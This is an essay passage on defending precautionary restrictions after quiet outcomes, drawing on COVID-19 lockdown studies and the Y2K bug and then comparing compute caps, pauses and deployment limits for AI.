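In June 2020, Seth Flaxman and colleagues, most of them at Imperial College, published the best-known estimate of the restrictions' effects in *Nature*. They estimated that measures in 11 European countries had prevented about 3.1 million deaths by early May (range 2.8 to 3.5 million), and that lockdowns alone had cut transmission by 81%. Pawson reports that news outlets ran headlines such as "lockdowns work", and that the Belgian state cited the paper in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

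Flaxman and colleagues began with recorded deaths, which researchers considered more reliable than recorded cases, according to *A comparative analysis of the effects of containment policies*. Deaths follow infections by about three weeks, so the team worked backwards to estimate how fast the virus had been spreading on each date. They let the rate of spread change only when a government introduced a measure, and assumed each measure had a similar effect in every country. Finally, they calculated how many people would have died without the measures and subtracted the number who did.

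The assumption about dates drew the sharpest criticism. Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, called the method circular. If the number each person infected fell gradually from 3 to 0.7 in March as people grew more cautious, a model that allows changes only on a few dates would have to represent the decline as a few steps. It would then attribute the biggest step to whichever measure fell on that date.

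Sweden never had a lockdown, but transmission fell there too. In the model, a ban on public events accounted for almost all of that fall, yet such bans had hardly any effect in the other ten countries. Kristian Soltesz, the lead author of a critique in *Nature*, explains in Lund University's *Model used to evaluate lockdowns was flawed* that governments had introduced their measures within a few weeks of each other, so the effect of each one could not be worked out from the death figures. He thought it entirely plausible that the measures had worked, but said the model could not be used to tell how well.

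Kuhbandner and Homburg went further and called the British lockdown superfluous. They reasoned that its effect on deaths could not have appeared until about 15 April, 23 days after it began, and that the growth in deaths had slowed steadily before then. That slowing is fair evidence that transmission was falling before the lockdown, and the government had already advised people to keep their distance a week earlier. But it does not show that the lockdown added nothing. The 23 days are only a typical delay, and many patients die earlier or later, so the effect would appear gradually over several weeks. They also suggested that transmission falls by itself as fewer people remain to be infected, but this cannot explain much of the drop. Even if 22% of people had been immune, the highest share that Knock and colleagues found in any region by December, the number of people each case infected would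 have fallen only from 2.8 to about 2.2.

The 3.1 million figure has a different weakness. Flaxman and colleagues calculated it against a baseline in which Europeans went on mixing as they did before the epidemic, even while millions of their neighbours died. Many would have stayed at home without an order, and some did. Pawson notes that British schools reported a significant fall in attendance before the government closed them. The figure is therefore a better estimate of what the virus could have done if nobody had responded than of what the laws achieved. The world-avoided models of the ozone layer have the same weakness.

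Some researchers have tried to remove this bias by subtracting the changes that occurred over the same weeks in a control group of places without the restriction. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* applied three methods to American data and found that the methods without a control group tended to overstate the effect of restrictions, because people were also changing their behaviour voluntarily.

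Comparisons between countries have given mixed results. Brauner and colleagues, in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, studied 41 countries and found that limiting gatherings to fewer than ten people, closing the riskiest businesses, and closing schools and universities each did more than a stay-at-home order, which had a modest effect. Kuhbandner and Homburg noted that Sweden had fewer deaths per person than Belgium, Italy, Spain or the United Kingdom. But Sweden also had several times more deaths per person than Norway, Denmark or Finland, so conclusions about its policy depend largely on which countries it is compared with.

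*Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission* explains why the comparisons are hard to make. Governments imposed measures because cases were rising, which can make strict countries look unsuccessful. They also combined the measures in different ways, and nobody could assign lockdowns at random. Müller, Padberg and colleagues reanalysed Germany's official evaluation with nine competing statistical methods in *Uncertainty and inconsistency of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical intervention effects* and found the estimated effects uncertain and inconsistent.

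The baseline, meaning what would have happened without the restriction, is the part of this dispute most relevant to defending an AI restriction. AI companies sometimes hold back a product without being required to, because it fails a safety test or because they fear lawsuits. An estimate of the harm a pause prevented would have to exclude harm the companies would have prevented anyway, or critics would point out that it was too high.

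### What one week was worth

In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its second report, which described the response as "too little, too late". The Inquiry rejected the criticism that the lockdown of 23 March 2020 was wrong, and said it should have come a week earlier. Knock and colleagues estimated through modelling that this would have reduced deaths in England by about 23,000 by 1 July. Their estimates for three starting dates are below.

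| Start of the first lockdown | Deaths in England by 1 July 2020 | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| 23 March, as happened | 48,600 | |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

The lockdown's start date mattered much more than its end date. Keeping the lockdown for two more weeks would have prevented an estimated 8,300 deaths by December, about a third as many as starting it one week earlier would have. A separate study, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, estimated that starting both voluntary distancing and the lockdown a week earlier would have prevented 34,000 deaths and shortened the lockdown from 69 days to 35.

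If that is right, acting early would have saved lives and halved the burden. This is a strong argument for precaution, but few people would have believed it in time. A government that locked down on 16 March, when there had been very few deaths since England's first on 5 March, would have looked far more heavy-handed than the one that waited, and a shorter, milder epidemic would have strengthened its critics' case. Knock and colleagues add that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, unless the government had also acted sooner in the autumn.

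Critics attacked the 23,000 figure immediately. UnHerd (2025) cited an analysis of many studies that found lockdowns reduced COVID deaths by just over 3% on average, and called a reduction of almost half "simply not credible". But an average over many countries does not show how much difference a week makes when an epidemic is doubling every few days.

A narrower complaint, about wording, did more harm. The Inquiry's executive summary said modelling had "established" that deaths would have fallen by 48%. The Office for Statistics Regulation objected in a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary conceded that the word was too definite. He noted that the main report said "estimated" and "could have", and that the finding about timing rested on all the evidence, not on one model. The Inquiry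 kept its conclusion, but its wording had made it easy to criticise. The case for acting earlier would have been just as strong if the summary had said that one model, by Knock and colleagues, estimated between about 10,000 and 33,000 avoidable deaths.

Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College produced the March 2020 projections, the estimate of 3.1 million deaths averted and the model behind the 23,000 figure. Someone who distrusts that group can dismiss all three, though their shared source doesn't make any of them wrong. A government that restricts AI would do better to commission its estimates from several teams, including at least one that had no part in the original warning.

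### Preparedness after the emergency

Gardner expected governments to spend heavily after the pandemic and then forget. In Britain, the government had virtually abandoned its 2011 strategy when the virus arrived, yet Hallett found in July 2024 that nobody had updated it. Wales still lacked a national risk register. Health officials told her that they now wanted to build flexible capabilities, such as testing, instead of detailed plans for one disease. The UK government responded with a review of national resilience, and has since said that it has made improvements but must go further. Hallett argues that preparing for a pandemic should be treated like defending against a hostile state. She also recognises why politicians resist spending money on an event that may never happen when they face more immediate needs.

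In the United States, the retreat had less to do with forgetting. Its supporters remembered the pandemic very well, but they thought the response had gone wrong. In August 2025 the health department cancelled about $500 million of projects to develop vaccines with mRNA, the technology behind the country's most widely used COVID-19 vaccines. In January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization, a decision that President Trump had justified partly by the organisation's handling of the pandemic. By autumn 2025, only about half of American adults trusted the CDC for reliable information about vaccines, according to polls by KFF, a health research organisation.

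## Account for a quiet outcome: the Y2K computer bug

Supporters of the COVID-19 restrictions could point to the people the virus had killed, but the people who repaired the world's computers before 1 January 2000 had very little to point to. Experts had warned that the date change might stop banks, power stations and hospitals, and organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars to prevent this. On the day, planes kept flying and the power stayed on. The Y2K (year 2000) effort did not limit what anyone could do, so it was not a restriction. But its defenders faced the same task as a government that has restricted AI and seen no catastrophe, because they had to explain to the people who had paid for it why nothing had happened.

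### Two digits for the year

In the 1960s and 1970s, programmers usually stored a year as two digits, so 1967 became 67. Computer storage was expensive, and few programmers expected their work to last until the end of the century. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve in the 1990s, told Congress that he had written such programs and had been proud of the space he saved.

A program that stores years as two digits cannot distinguish 2000 from 1900. It would calculate the age of a customer born in 1960 as 99 − 60 = 39 in 1999, but as 00 − 60 = −60 in 2000. It would also sort 2000 before 1999. Such errors could lead to a silly bill or a rejected bank card, or stop the program altogether. Martyn Thomas's *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) describes some early cases. In 1992, for example, a 104-year-old American woman, born in "88", was invited to join a class of four-year-olds.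 Thomas led Deloitte's consulting work on Y2K and later audited the repairs at Britain's air traffic control service, so he knew the problem well but had also been paid to work on it.

The fault could also be in embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, medical devices and factory machines. Nobody knew how many of these chips kept track of the date, or what they would do if they got it wrong.

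Programmers could repair software by rewriting every date with a four-digit year, but this was slow because all the systems that exchanged data had to change together. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept the two-digit years but had programs read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This postponed the fault until 2020. Many companies bought new systems instead.

### The campaign and its cost

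A U.S. Senate report recounts that in November 1997 Senator Robert Bennett complained to President Clinton in a letter that nobody was leading the work nationally. Three months later Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, chaired by John Koskinen. The Council had no practical way to regulate every company before the deadline, so it set up more than 20 working groups, in each of which a federal agency and one industry's trade associations shared what they had learned. Congress passed a law that limited the liability of companies that disclosed Y2K information in good faith.

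Bennett also chaired the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999), which held hearings and wrote to hundreds of organisations, partly to get their top managers interested. After almost a year of work, the committee wrote that it could not predict what would happen because "the data simply does not exist."

The British government aimed to "ensure no material disruption" to essential public services, according to the National Audit Office's *The Millennium Threat* (1999). It set up a company, Action 2000, to advise businesses and check on progress. The BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago* quotes Margaret Beckett, the minister in charge, as saying the bug could "wreak havoc". By 1997, Thomas says, most audit firms had also told clients to get their critical systems certified so that the auditors could approve their accounts.

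The United States spent about $100 billion, of which the federal government spent about $8.5 billion. The worldwide total is much less certain. Koskinen put it at about $200 billion in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?*, a January 2000 interview, while a *Newsweek* journalist estimated $500 billion. Thomas gives a range of $300 billion to $500 billion but says it is not well evidenced. In Britain, preparing central government's computers cost an estimated £380 million and the public information campaign cost £16 million, according to Hansard's *Millennium Bug*.

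### What officials reported

The Senate committee published its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), on 29 February, the day it disbanded. Organisations had reported hundreds of computer problems since the new year and had fixed most of them quickly. Some credit card companies charged customers twice, some Medicare payments were late, and a spy satellite system worked poorly for a while. The committee judged that "the level of effort was justified" and the spending necessary. It relied on the testimony and research available in 1998 and early 1999, which is a fair way to judge decisions made then.

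The committee also admitted that some forecasts had been badly wrong. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail, but tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%. Koskinen thought that 30 to 50 billion chips were in use, so the forecast implied roughly a billion failures and the tests implied a few hundred thousand. For example, managers at Heathrow Airport told Thomas, who was helping with its Y2K repairs, that they would have to close the airport if the lifts failed. Koskinen says that after about a year of testing, engineers found that lifts did not have a problem.

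The better estimate came too late to save much money. If officials had reviewed the results of the chip tests in early 1999, they might have ended some of the checking sooner.

The committee had expected the United States to cope but called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations had sponsored to help countries share information, was more defensive. It complained of "second guessing" by people who had not taken part in the work and now asked whether spending less would have been enough.

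In January 2000 a British MP, Andrew Robathan, asked Beckett whether the money had been well spent. She answered that spending had come in slightly below forecast, had used existing budgets, and had dealt with problems that would otherwise have disrupted public services (Hansard, 2000). Robathan replied, "what bug?" Beckett had given reasons to think the money had done some good, but had not said how much harm it had prevented.

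### The sceptic's case

The Australian economist John Quiggin argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. He was not judging only in hindsight, because he had written in newspaper articles in 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble.

He argues first that computers make mistakes all the time and that organisations know how to cope. Where a failure would be dangerous, engineers build in protection, such as level-crossing gates that drop shut when the power fails. Date calculations were known to be error-prone, so a competent designer would not let anything vital depend on them. Embedded chips were an especially unlikely source of disaster, because replacing a battery could reset a chip's clock, and a machine that needed the right date would already have failed.

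Most organisations could therefore have used "fix on failure", repairing faults as they appeared instead of searching for them beforehand. Quiggin would have made an exception for critical systems that must run continuously, such as aircraft navigation.

Quiggin also thinks that officials had enough evidence by mid-1999 to change course. Many computers had to handle dates in 2000 well before that year began, because they dealt with expiry dates, forecasts or financial years that began in 1999. The consultancy Gartner expected about 35% of failures to occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical system failure in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

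That reasoning is good evidence against widespread collapse, but it does not rule out a few serious failures. Suppose ten critical systems were on course to fail in 2000. Gartner's ratio would imply about five failures in 1999, and if failures were independent, the chance of seeing none would be less than 1%. With only two such systems, the chance would be about one in three. Large organisations had also repaired many of their systems by then, so Quiggin's argument depends mainly on poorly prepared organisations that had already started their 2000 financial year without trouble.

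His most striking evidence comes from countries that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British body, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw all but essential embassy staff from some countries. Yet Europe was evidently unaffected before midnight reached New York, and small businesses and schools that had done nothing reopened in January with few problems.

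Quiggin explains the spending by who would be blamed if systems failed. A manager who recommended waiting would get little thanks for saving money and would be in serious trouble if a system failed, while one who recommended checking everything was safe because he could credit any quiet outcome to his own work. The threat of lawsuits made this imbalance worse, especially in the United States, and Quiggin thinks this helps to explain why the alarm was greatest in English-speaking countries. Koskinen described the same pressure when he defended the spending, saying that a company whose systems had failed in January could not have excused itself by pointing to the money it had saved.

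Finally, Quiggin complains that nobody checked afterwards whether the money had been well spent. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its official account was a 17-page report with no cost-benefit analysis. The final report of the President's Council was about 30 pages long and mostly described what the Council had done. Quiggin wants governments to evaluate preventive programmes after they end, and to appoint someone to argue against a consensus, as the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate" once argued against candidates for sainthood.

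### What testing had found

The best reply to Quiggin is the list of faults that engineers found before January 1, 2000. Because this evidence about the mechanism does not depend on the quiet outcome, it could persuade someone like Martin in the earlier Bayes example.

Engineers could test a system by setting its clock forward. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system shut down and no one could get in or out. A Swedish nuclear plant tried it in 1998, and the computers shut down the reactor. Thomas also lists an error that would have stopped Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing, and one on BP's oil platforms that the company thought justified its whole Y2K programme. About 10% of Visa's card terminals could not handle cards that expired after 1999.

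These cases show the fault was real, but not that it would have caused a disaster. The Swedish reactor shut down, which is what Quiggin would expect of a well-designed system. The International Y2K Cooperation Center itself said that too few people had asked "So what?" and noted that a "failure" of industrial equipment often meant that managers would get wrong information while the service kept running.

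*The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) reports a survey of systems at Cambridge University, where Ross Anderson was a computer security researcher. The survey covered all of the university's more than one hundred departments and colleges, from hospital laboratories to student kitchens, and he published the findings three weeks before 1 January 2000. None of the faults would have done serious harm even if everyone had ignored them until then. If an electronic door lock failed, for example, someone could fit an ordinary metal one in half an hour. Anderson concluded that the average small business owner, who was doing nothing, was behaving quite rationally.

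His finding is more persuasive because he had taken the bug seriously. He had bought a country house with a well and a wood stove partly because of it. In July 1998 he had given the university a forecast with a 5% chance of serious national disruption, a 15% chance of lesser disruption at home, a 60% chance of trouble arriving indirectly through business failures abroad, and a 20% chance of no measurable damage, which was the actual outcome.

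Anderson still worried about big banks, with good reason. In 1986 he had worked for a British bank that was installing new accounting software with two-digit years. His manager worked out that 180-day deposit accounts would break 180 days before the millennium, followed by 90-day accounts and finally ordinary current accounts. The bank rejected the warning and later spent a fortune on repairs. Repairs on this scale had to begin before anything broke. Koskinen said that American government agencies had begun a coordinated effort in 1995 and were still repairing systems in mid-1999.

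### Why the unprepared countries coped

The Senate committee had four explanations for the lack of trouble abroad. Outsiders had known little about how much other countries depended on computers. They had also underestimated how much repair work those countries did in the last two months of 1999, although some of it only postponed the problem by setting clocks back. Multinational companies had fixed their foreign offices and pressed local suppliers to do the same. Many countries had staff on standby or switched to manual operation, so they could deal with faults quickly.

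Repairs had also become cheaper for those who waited. In 1996, experts estimated that repairs would cost $1 to $2 for each line of a program and expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. Instead, the price fell to a few cents because programmers developed good automatic tools. Latecomers could skip checking equipment, such as lifts, that others had already tested.

Quiggin answers some of this. He says it is absurd to describe Italy as a country without computers, and that countries with older systems should have had more trouble with two-digit dates, not less. He also asks why Australia didn't rely on American tools and information if Italy could.

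It is fair to ask whether Australia could have waited, but not everyone could have, because somebody had to build the tools and test the lifts. Koskinen thought that the big banks would never have finished if everyone had waited until early 1999.

Italy is also a weaker example than it looks, because it did spend money. Figures from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which Thomas reproduces, put Italian spending in 1999 at $2.5 billion. The center divided spending by the number of telephone lines to allow for the size of each country's computer networks, which gives about $97 per line in Italy and $195 in the United States. Italy therefore spent about half as much on this measure and got much the same result. The comparison is weak evidence of what would have happened without repairs, but it suggests that some of the American money bought very little.

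### Who was right

Quiggin is right about small businesses, most embedded chips and the failure to evaluate the programme. The President's Council reported that more than 70% of companies had already had Y2K faults before the new year, and that the public had noticed almost none of them. This supports his case, because fix on failure seems to have worked well there. The officials are right about the large financial and administrative systems, where engineers had found the fault in the code and repairs took years. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin accepted in his blog post *Y2K* that programmers in large organisations had fixed plenty of bugs. He objected to the rest of the work, including an instruction to check whether microwave ovens were ready for 2000.

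Nobody knows how the $100 billion was divided between the two kinds of work, but the split matters a great deal. Suppose, as an invented example, that an unrepaired bug would have cost the United States $1 trillion and that the work would have prevented 90% of the damage. The break-even probability for the whole programme is then $100 billion divided by $900 billion, or about 11%. If half of the money went to critical systems and delivered 95% of the benefit, the break-even probability for that half is about 6%. The other half cost $50 billion and prevented at most $45 billion of damage, so it was a waste even if the danger was certain. As with the ozone treaty, the weaker part is not visible in the figure for the whole package.

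The break-even test also works for a single system. If repairs cost the same before and after a failure, checking in advance is worthwhile only when it costs less than the expected damage, which is the chance of a fault multiplied by the damage it would do before anyone repaired it. If a shop would pay $2,000 to check a computer with a 10% chance of printing wrong dates, and wrong dates would lose it $500, the expected damage is $50 and the owner should wait. The choice was harder for the food company Kraft, which tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates, of which about three had faults. If each test had cost $500 (an invented figure), Kraft would have paid about $139,000 for each fault it found. The testing might still have been worthwhile, because a faulty controller could leave food undercooked, and Kraft would have to destroy any food it was unsure about.

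The test also shows when fix on failure is dangerous. The damage grows if many systems fail in the same week and programmers are scarce, which was the particular fear about Y2K, and it can also grow if nobody notices the fault. From January 2000, a computer program in nine British hospitals miscalculated pregnant women's ages, and more than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. The laboratories told women at high risk that they needed no further tests. Doctors learned of the fault only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition, when it was too late to undo the harm.

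For AI, fix on failure suits harms that people notice quickly and can reverse. A company can correct a customer service system that quotes the wrong prices, but it cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, once thieves have copied them. A restriction is easier to justify if the government limits it to harms that are slow to notice or impossible to reverse, and says openly that it will leave other harms to be fixed as they arise.

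### Side benefits as a defence

A side benefit is a gain from a precaution that people can see even if the feared harm never comes. Officials relied heavily on such gains after January 2000. According to the Senate committee, many organisations learned for the first time what computer systems they had. The US Postal Service completely renovated its systems. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) listed some 80 benefits and lessons, and reported that one region of the customs service had cut its local administrative systems by almost 60% without becoming less effective.

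This defence does not depend on estimating what would have happened otherwise, but it does not show that the danger was real. A critic can reply that a government that wanted better computers should have bought them openly, without frightening people. Some of the improvements would have come anyway. Koskinen said that companies often replaced systems they had already planned to replace within two or three years.

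For that reason, it is better to deduct side benefits from the cost. Suppose a company buys a $1 million system three years early. At 5% interest, and ignoring later replacements, the precaution has cost it about $136,000, because it would have spent the rest anyway. If a quarter of the American $100 billion went on purchases like this, the true cost of the precaution was nearer $78 billion. Critics who quote the full $100 billion overstate the waste, and officials who count the new computers as a benefit should not also deduct them from the cost.

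The British report did include one estimate of a repair's value. The Inland Revenue, the tax authority, spent £30 million on its systems and thought that a failure could have cost up to ten times as much. At that upper figure, fully effective repairs were worth making if the probability of failure was above about 10%. Dozens of such estimates would have answered Quiggin better than a list of lessons.

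### What the public believed, then and later

Shortly before the date change, most Americans thought the Y2K warnings were justified, although the story is often told as if the public called Y2K a hoax as soon as nothing happened. Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* (2000) reports that, of 622 American adults interviewed on 28 December 1999, 59% called the warnings a necessary precaution and 38% called them an overreaction. Only 37% thought major problems in the United States were likely, although 70% expected them abroad. CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns* (1999) reports that Clinton had also predicted "no major national breakdowns", so both the government and most of the public expected a quiet night at home.

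CBS News' *Poll* (2000) asked 707 adults on 2 January why there had been so few problems. Of these, 63% credited the time and effort spent on repairs, while 32% said the problems had not been serious to begin with. The share of sceptics was about the same as before the new year.

Commentators and some business owners were quicker to mock. In a newspaper column of 16 January, Wood (2000) invited readers to comfort themselves by remembering the terrifying forecasts. In *Hoteliers angry over millennium bug hype* (2000), published in the trade magazine The Caterer, British hoteliers said that people with vested interests had exaggerated the danger to make money. One complained that his government had wasted £450 million while Italy spent £1.9 million, though the Italian figure cannot have covered more than a small fraction of what Italians spent. Action 2000 had added to these critics' anger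 unnecessarily a few months earlier by calling complacent hoteliers "foolhardy in the extreme".

Defenders of the Y2K work also made their case immediately. Marketing Week's *Millennium bug immunisation has given UK technological edge* (2000) compared the critics to people who vaccinate a school and then complain that there is no diphtheria.

Public opinion eventually favored the critics' view. In January 2024, YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans and asked those aged 30 and over to choose between two descriptions of Y2K. Of that group, 68% chose an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources, 14% chose a serious problem that people had managed effectively, and 18% were unsure.

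The two polls are not strictly comparable. CBS telephoned a random sample, while YouGov used an online panel, and some of YouGov's respondents had been children in 1999. YouGov's wording also tied exaggeration to waste, which CBS did not mention. But opinion almost certainly changed, because even if everyone who was unsure in YouGov's poll had credited the repairs, the total would have reached only 32%, about half the share in 2000.

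No poll explains why opinion changed. People knew from the first day that almost nothing had gone wrong, so learning that cannot have changed their minds. A likely reason is that they remembered the widespread warnings but forgot the repairs, which most of them had never seen. Hardly anyone still had the job of reminding them. The Senate committee closed in February 2000, the International Y2K Cooperation Center was due to close the next day, and the President's Council closed that spring, as reported in Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000). For a government that restricts AI, a favourable poll just after the danger has passed would therefore be poor evidence of public opinion ten years later, when the government may be asking people to accept another restriction.

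YouGov's respondents were readier to approve of the response than to believe in the danger. More of them approved than disapproved of how the government and companies had handled the problem. Some people apparently think a precaution can be reasonable even if it turns out to have been unnecessary, and the Senate committee had asked to be judged by that standard.

The Conversation reports that people who deny climate change or campaign against vaccines often cite Y2K as proof that experts can't be trusted. Thomas rejects that argument, but he concedes that some of the exaggeration came from consultants with something to sell, and that some was a "necessary step" to get people to act. Exaggerating may have worked in 1998, but it also gave the critics their strongest argument.

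### Why business supported this precaution

Phillimore and Davison (2002), in *A precautionary tale*, see Y2K as an unexpected example of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a possible danger before they have full scientific certainty. It was unexpected because the corporations and governments that championed precaution against Y2K routinely opposed it for global warming and other environmental dangers.

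Several factors seem to explain the difference. A bank that repaired its computers protected itself first, whereas a company that cuts its carbon emissions pays the full cost and shares the benefit with the world. The deadline was fixed, so nobody could propose waiting another five years. Auditors and the threat of lawsuits made delay risky for individual managers. Companies spent much of the money on equipment they wanted anyway, and the industry that had caused the problem earned more by fixing it. Countries also had a reason to help each other, because a company's repairs were of limited use if its foreign suppliers stopped working.

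AI developers have some of these motives when a fault would hurt them directly. For example, a company will pay to stop its system from leaking customers' data because a leak would drive those customers away. Developers have much less motive to pause. A pause has no natural deadline and would stop the work that brings in revenue, and most of the people it protected would not be the developer's customers.

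## Choose between a compute cap, a pause and a deployment limit

Engineers set clocks forward and watched systems fail, so people who defended the Y2K repairs had some evidence that did not depend on how little went wrong in 2000. Whether a government that restricts AI will have similar evidence depends largely on the restriction it chooses.

| | Deployment limit | Pause | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
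| Who pays, and when | Waiting users, and a developer that has already paid for training, from the planned release date | Developers, investors and chip makers at once, and would-be users later | The largest developers, from their next big training run |
| When the benefit would come | Soon after the planned release | When developers would have finished a dangerous system, perhaps years later | Gradually, if smaller training runs produce safer systems |
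| What officials can measure meanwhile | What the model does in tests | Safety research on existing systems | Chips, electricity and computing used |
| What remains after a quiet outcome | Test results for the model itself | The original forecast, and any systems that others built | Proof that developers obeyed |

A deployment limit is the easiest to justify, because testers can examine the model while the public waits for it. Test results can raise or lower belief that the model is dangerous, whereas an absence of visible harm can only lower it. Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models but also 10% of safe ones. Someone who thinks a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous should raise that estimate to about 89% if the test flags it, and lower it to about 18% if it doesn't. If the model passes, the government can lift the limit and publish the reason.

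A deployment limit applies only after a model has been trained, when the danger may already exist. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explains why a finished model is hard to contain. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but anyone who has its weights can run it on a few. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves many copies on different machines, and nobody knows how to prove to another government that a developer has deleted all of them. The developer may also be using the model for its own research, so a limit on public release alone would miss some of the risk. Barnett adds that tests often miss important abilities.

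A pause comes before there is a model to steal, but it leaves testers nothing to examine. For example, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect its weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay, in an announcement quoted in the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Testers will be able to examine the model once it exists, but Anthropic will have trained it under the better safeguards, so they will not learn what the November version would have done. When only some developers pause, the systems that others build in the meantime offer a partial comparison, which a worldwide pause would remove.

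A compute cap produces plenty of records that would show whether developers had obeyed it. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, so inspectors could check how much a developer had used. To claim that the cap had prevented harm, a government would also have to show that models above the limit would have been more dangerous than those below it.

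### What a compute threshold measures

Lawmakers like to base AI rules on computing power, as a proxy for danger, because officials can count it before a model exists. The unit is the operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on safety at large AI developers, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. The law uses this threshold to decide which developers must publish safety information, whereas a cap would forbid anyone to exceed it.

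Figures that Anthropic published on 4 December 2026 make a compute cap harder to defend. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Outside estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which get more out of the same amount of computing.

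IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports his colleague Sam McCandlish as saying that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss some highly capable models, and that relying on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. That makes the recommendation more credible than if it mainly burdened competitors.

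After this, a government cannot credibly tell the public that models below 10^26 operations are safe and models above it are dangerous. Lowering the line to 10^25 would help for a while. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold to sixtyfold each year. At the slowest rate, a system that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in about two years, and at the fastest, in about seven months. A government that adopts a cap should therefore say from the start that it expects to lower the cap. Otherwise each reduction could look like a broken promise, as England's second lockdown did.

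The disclosure also affects the break-even probability. In the earlier example, a restriction that prevented 80% of the harm had a break-even probability of 12.5%. If developers could reach most of the dangerous abilities below the cap, and it therefore prevented only 20% of the harm, the break-even probability would rise to 50%. After a quiet outcome, someone like Martin, who doubted from the start that the restriction worked, could point out that capable models had kept appearing below the cap.

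Defenders of a cap can reasonably reply that Anthropic said "most" of its models, not all. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the news bad for agreements that rely on checking computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied in the thread that the company's strongest models may well have used more than 10^26 operations. In his example, if Claude Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 and surpassing it would take more. A cap at that level would still constrain the most advanced work, though probably not for long. Another participant concluded that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Kaplan himself still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

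### Other things a government could cap

A limit on single training runs would leave most of a large developer's computing unaffected. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Under the rough assumptions that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest goes to serving customers and running the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

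In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) favours restricting the computing that companies use for research. In his model, software progress is proportional to research labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45, so halving research computing while labour stays the same slows progress by about 27%. However, a company could make up the loss with about 76% more labour, which AI systems can increasingly supply. Inspectors would also have to distinguish research from serving customers on the same chips, which is harder than measuring a single large training run.

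Officials could also limit the results of training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and commit not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Better algorithms lower the loss, as does more computing. Kaplan welcomes the idea but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could add dangerous skills without changing it. A limit on loss would also be hard to explain to voters, who can more easily picture a data centre.

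Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures bear more directly on the danger than counts of computing operations do, but outsiders may be unable to check them. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's assessors found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. According to Tadepalli, METR attributed 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, while he calculates that the share is below 50%. A government that based a restriction on this evidence would ask the public to trust numbers that well-informed people interpret differently.

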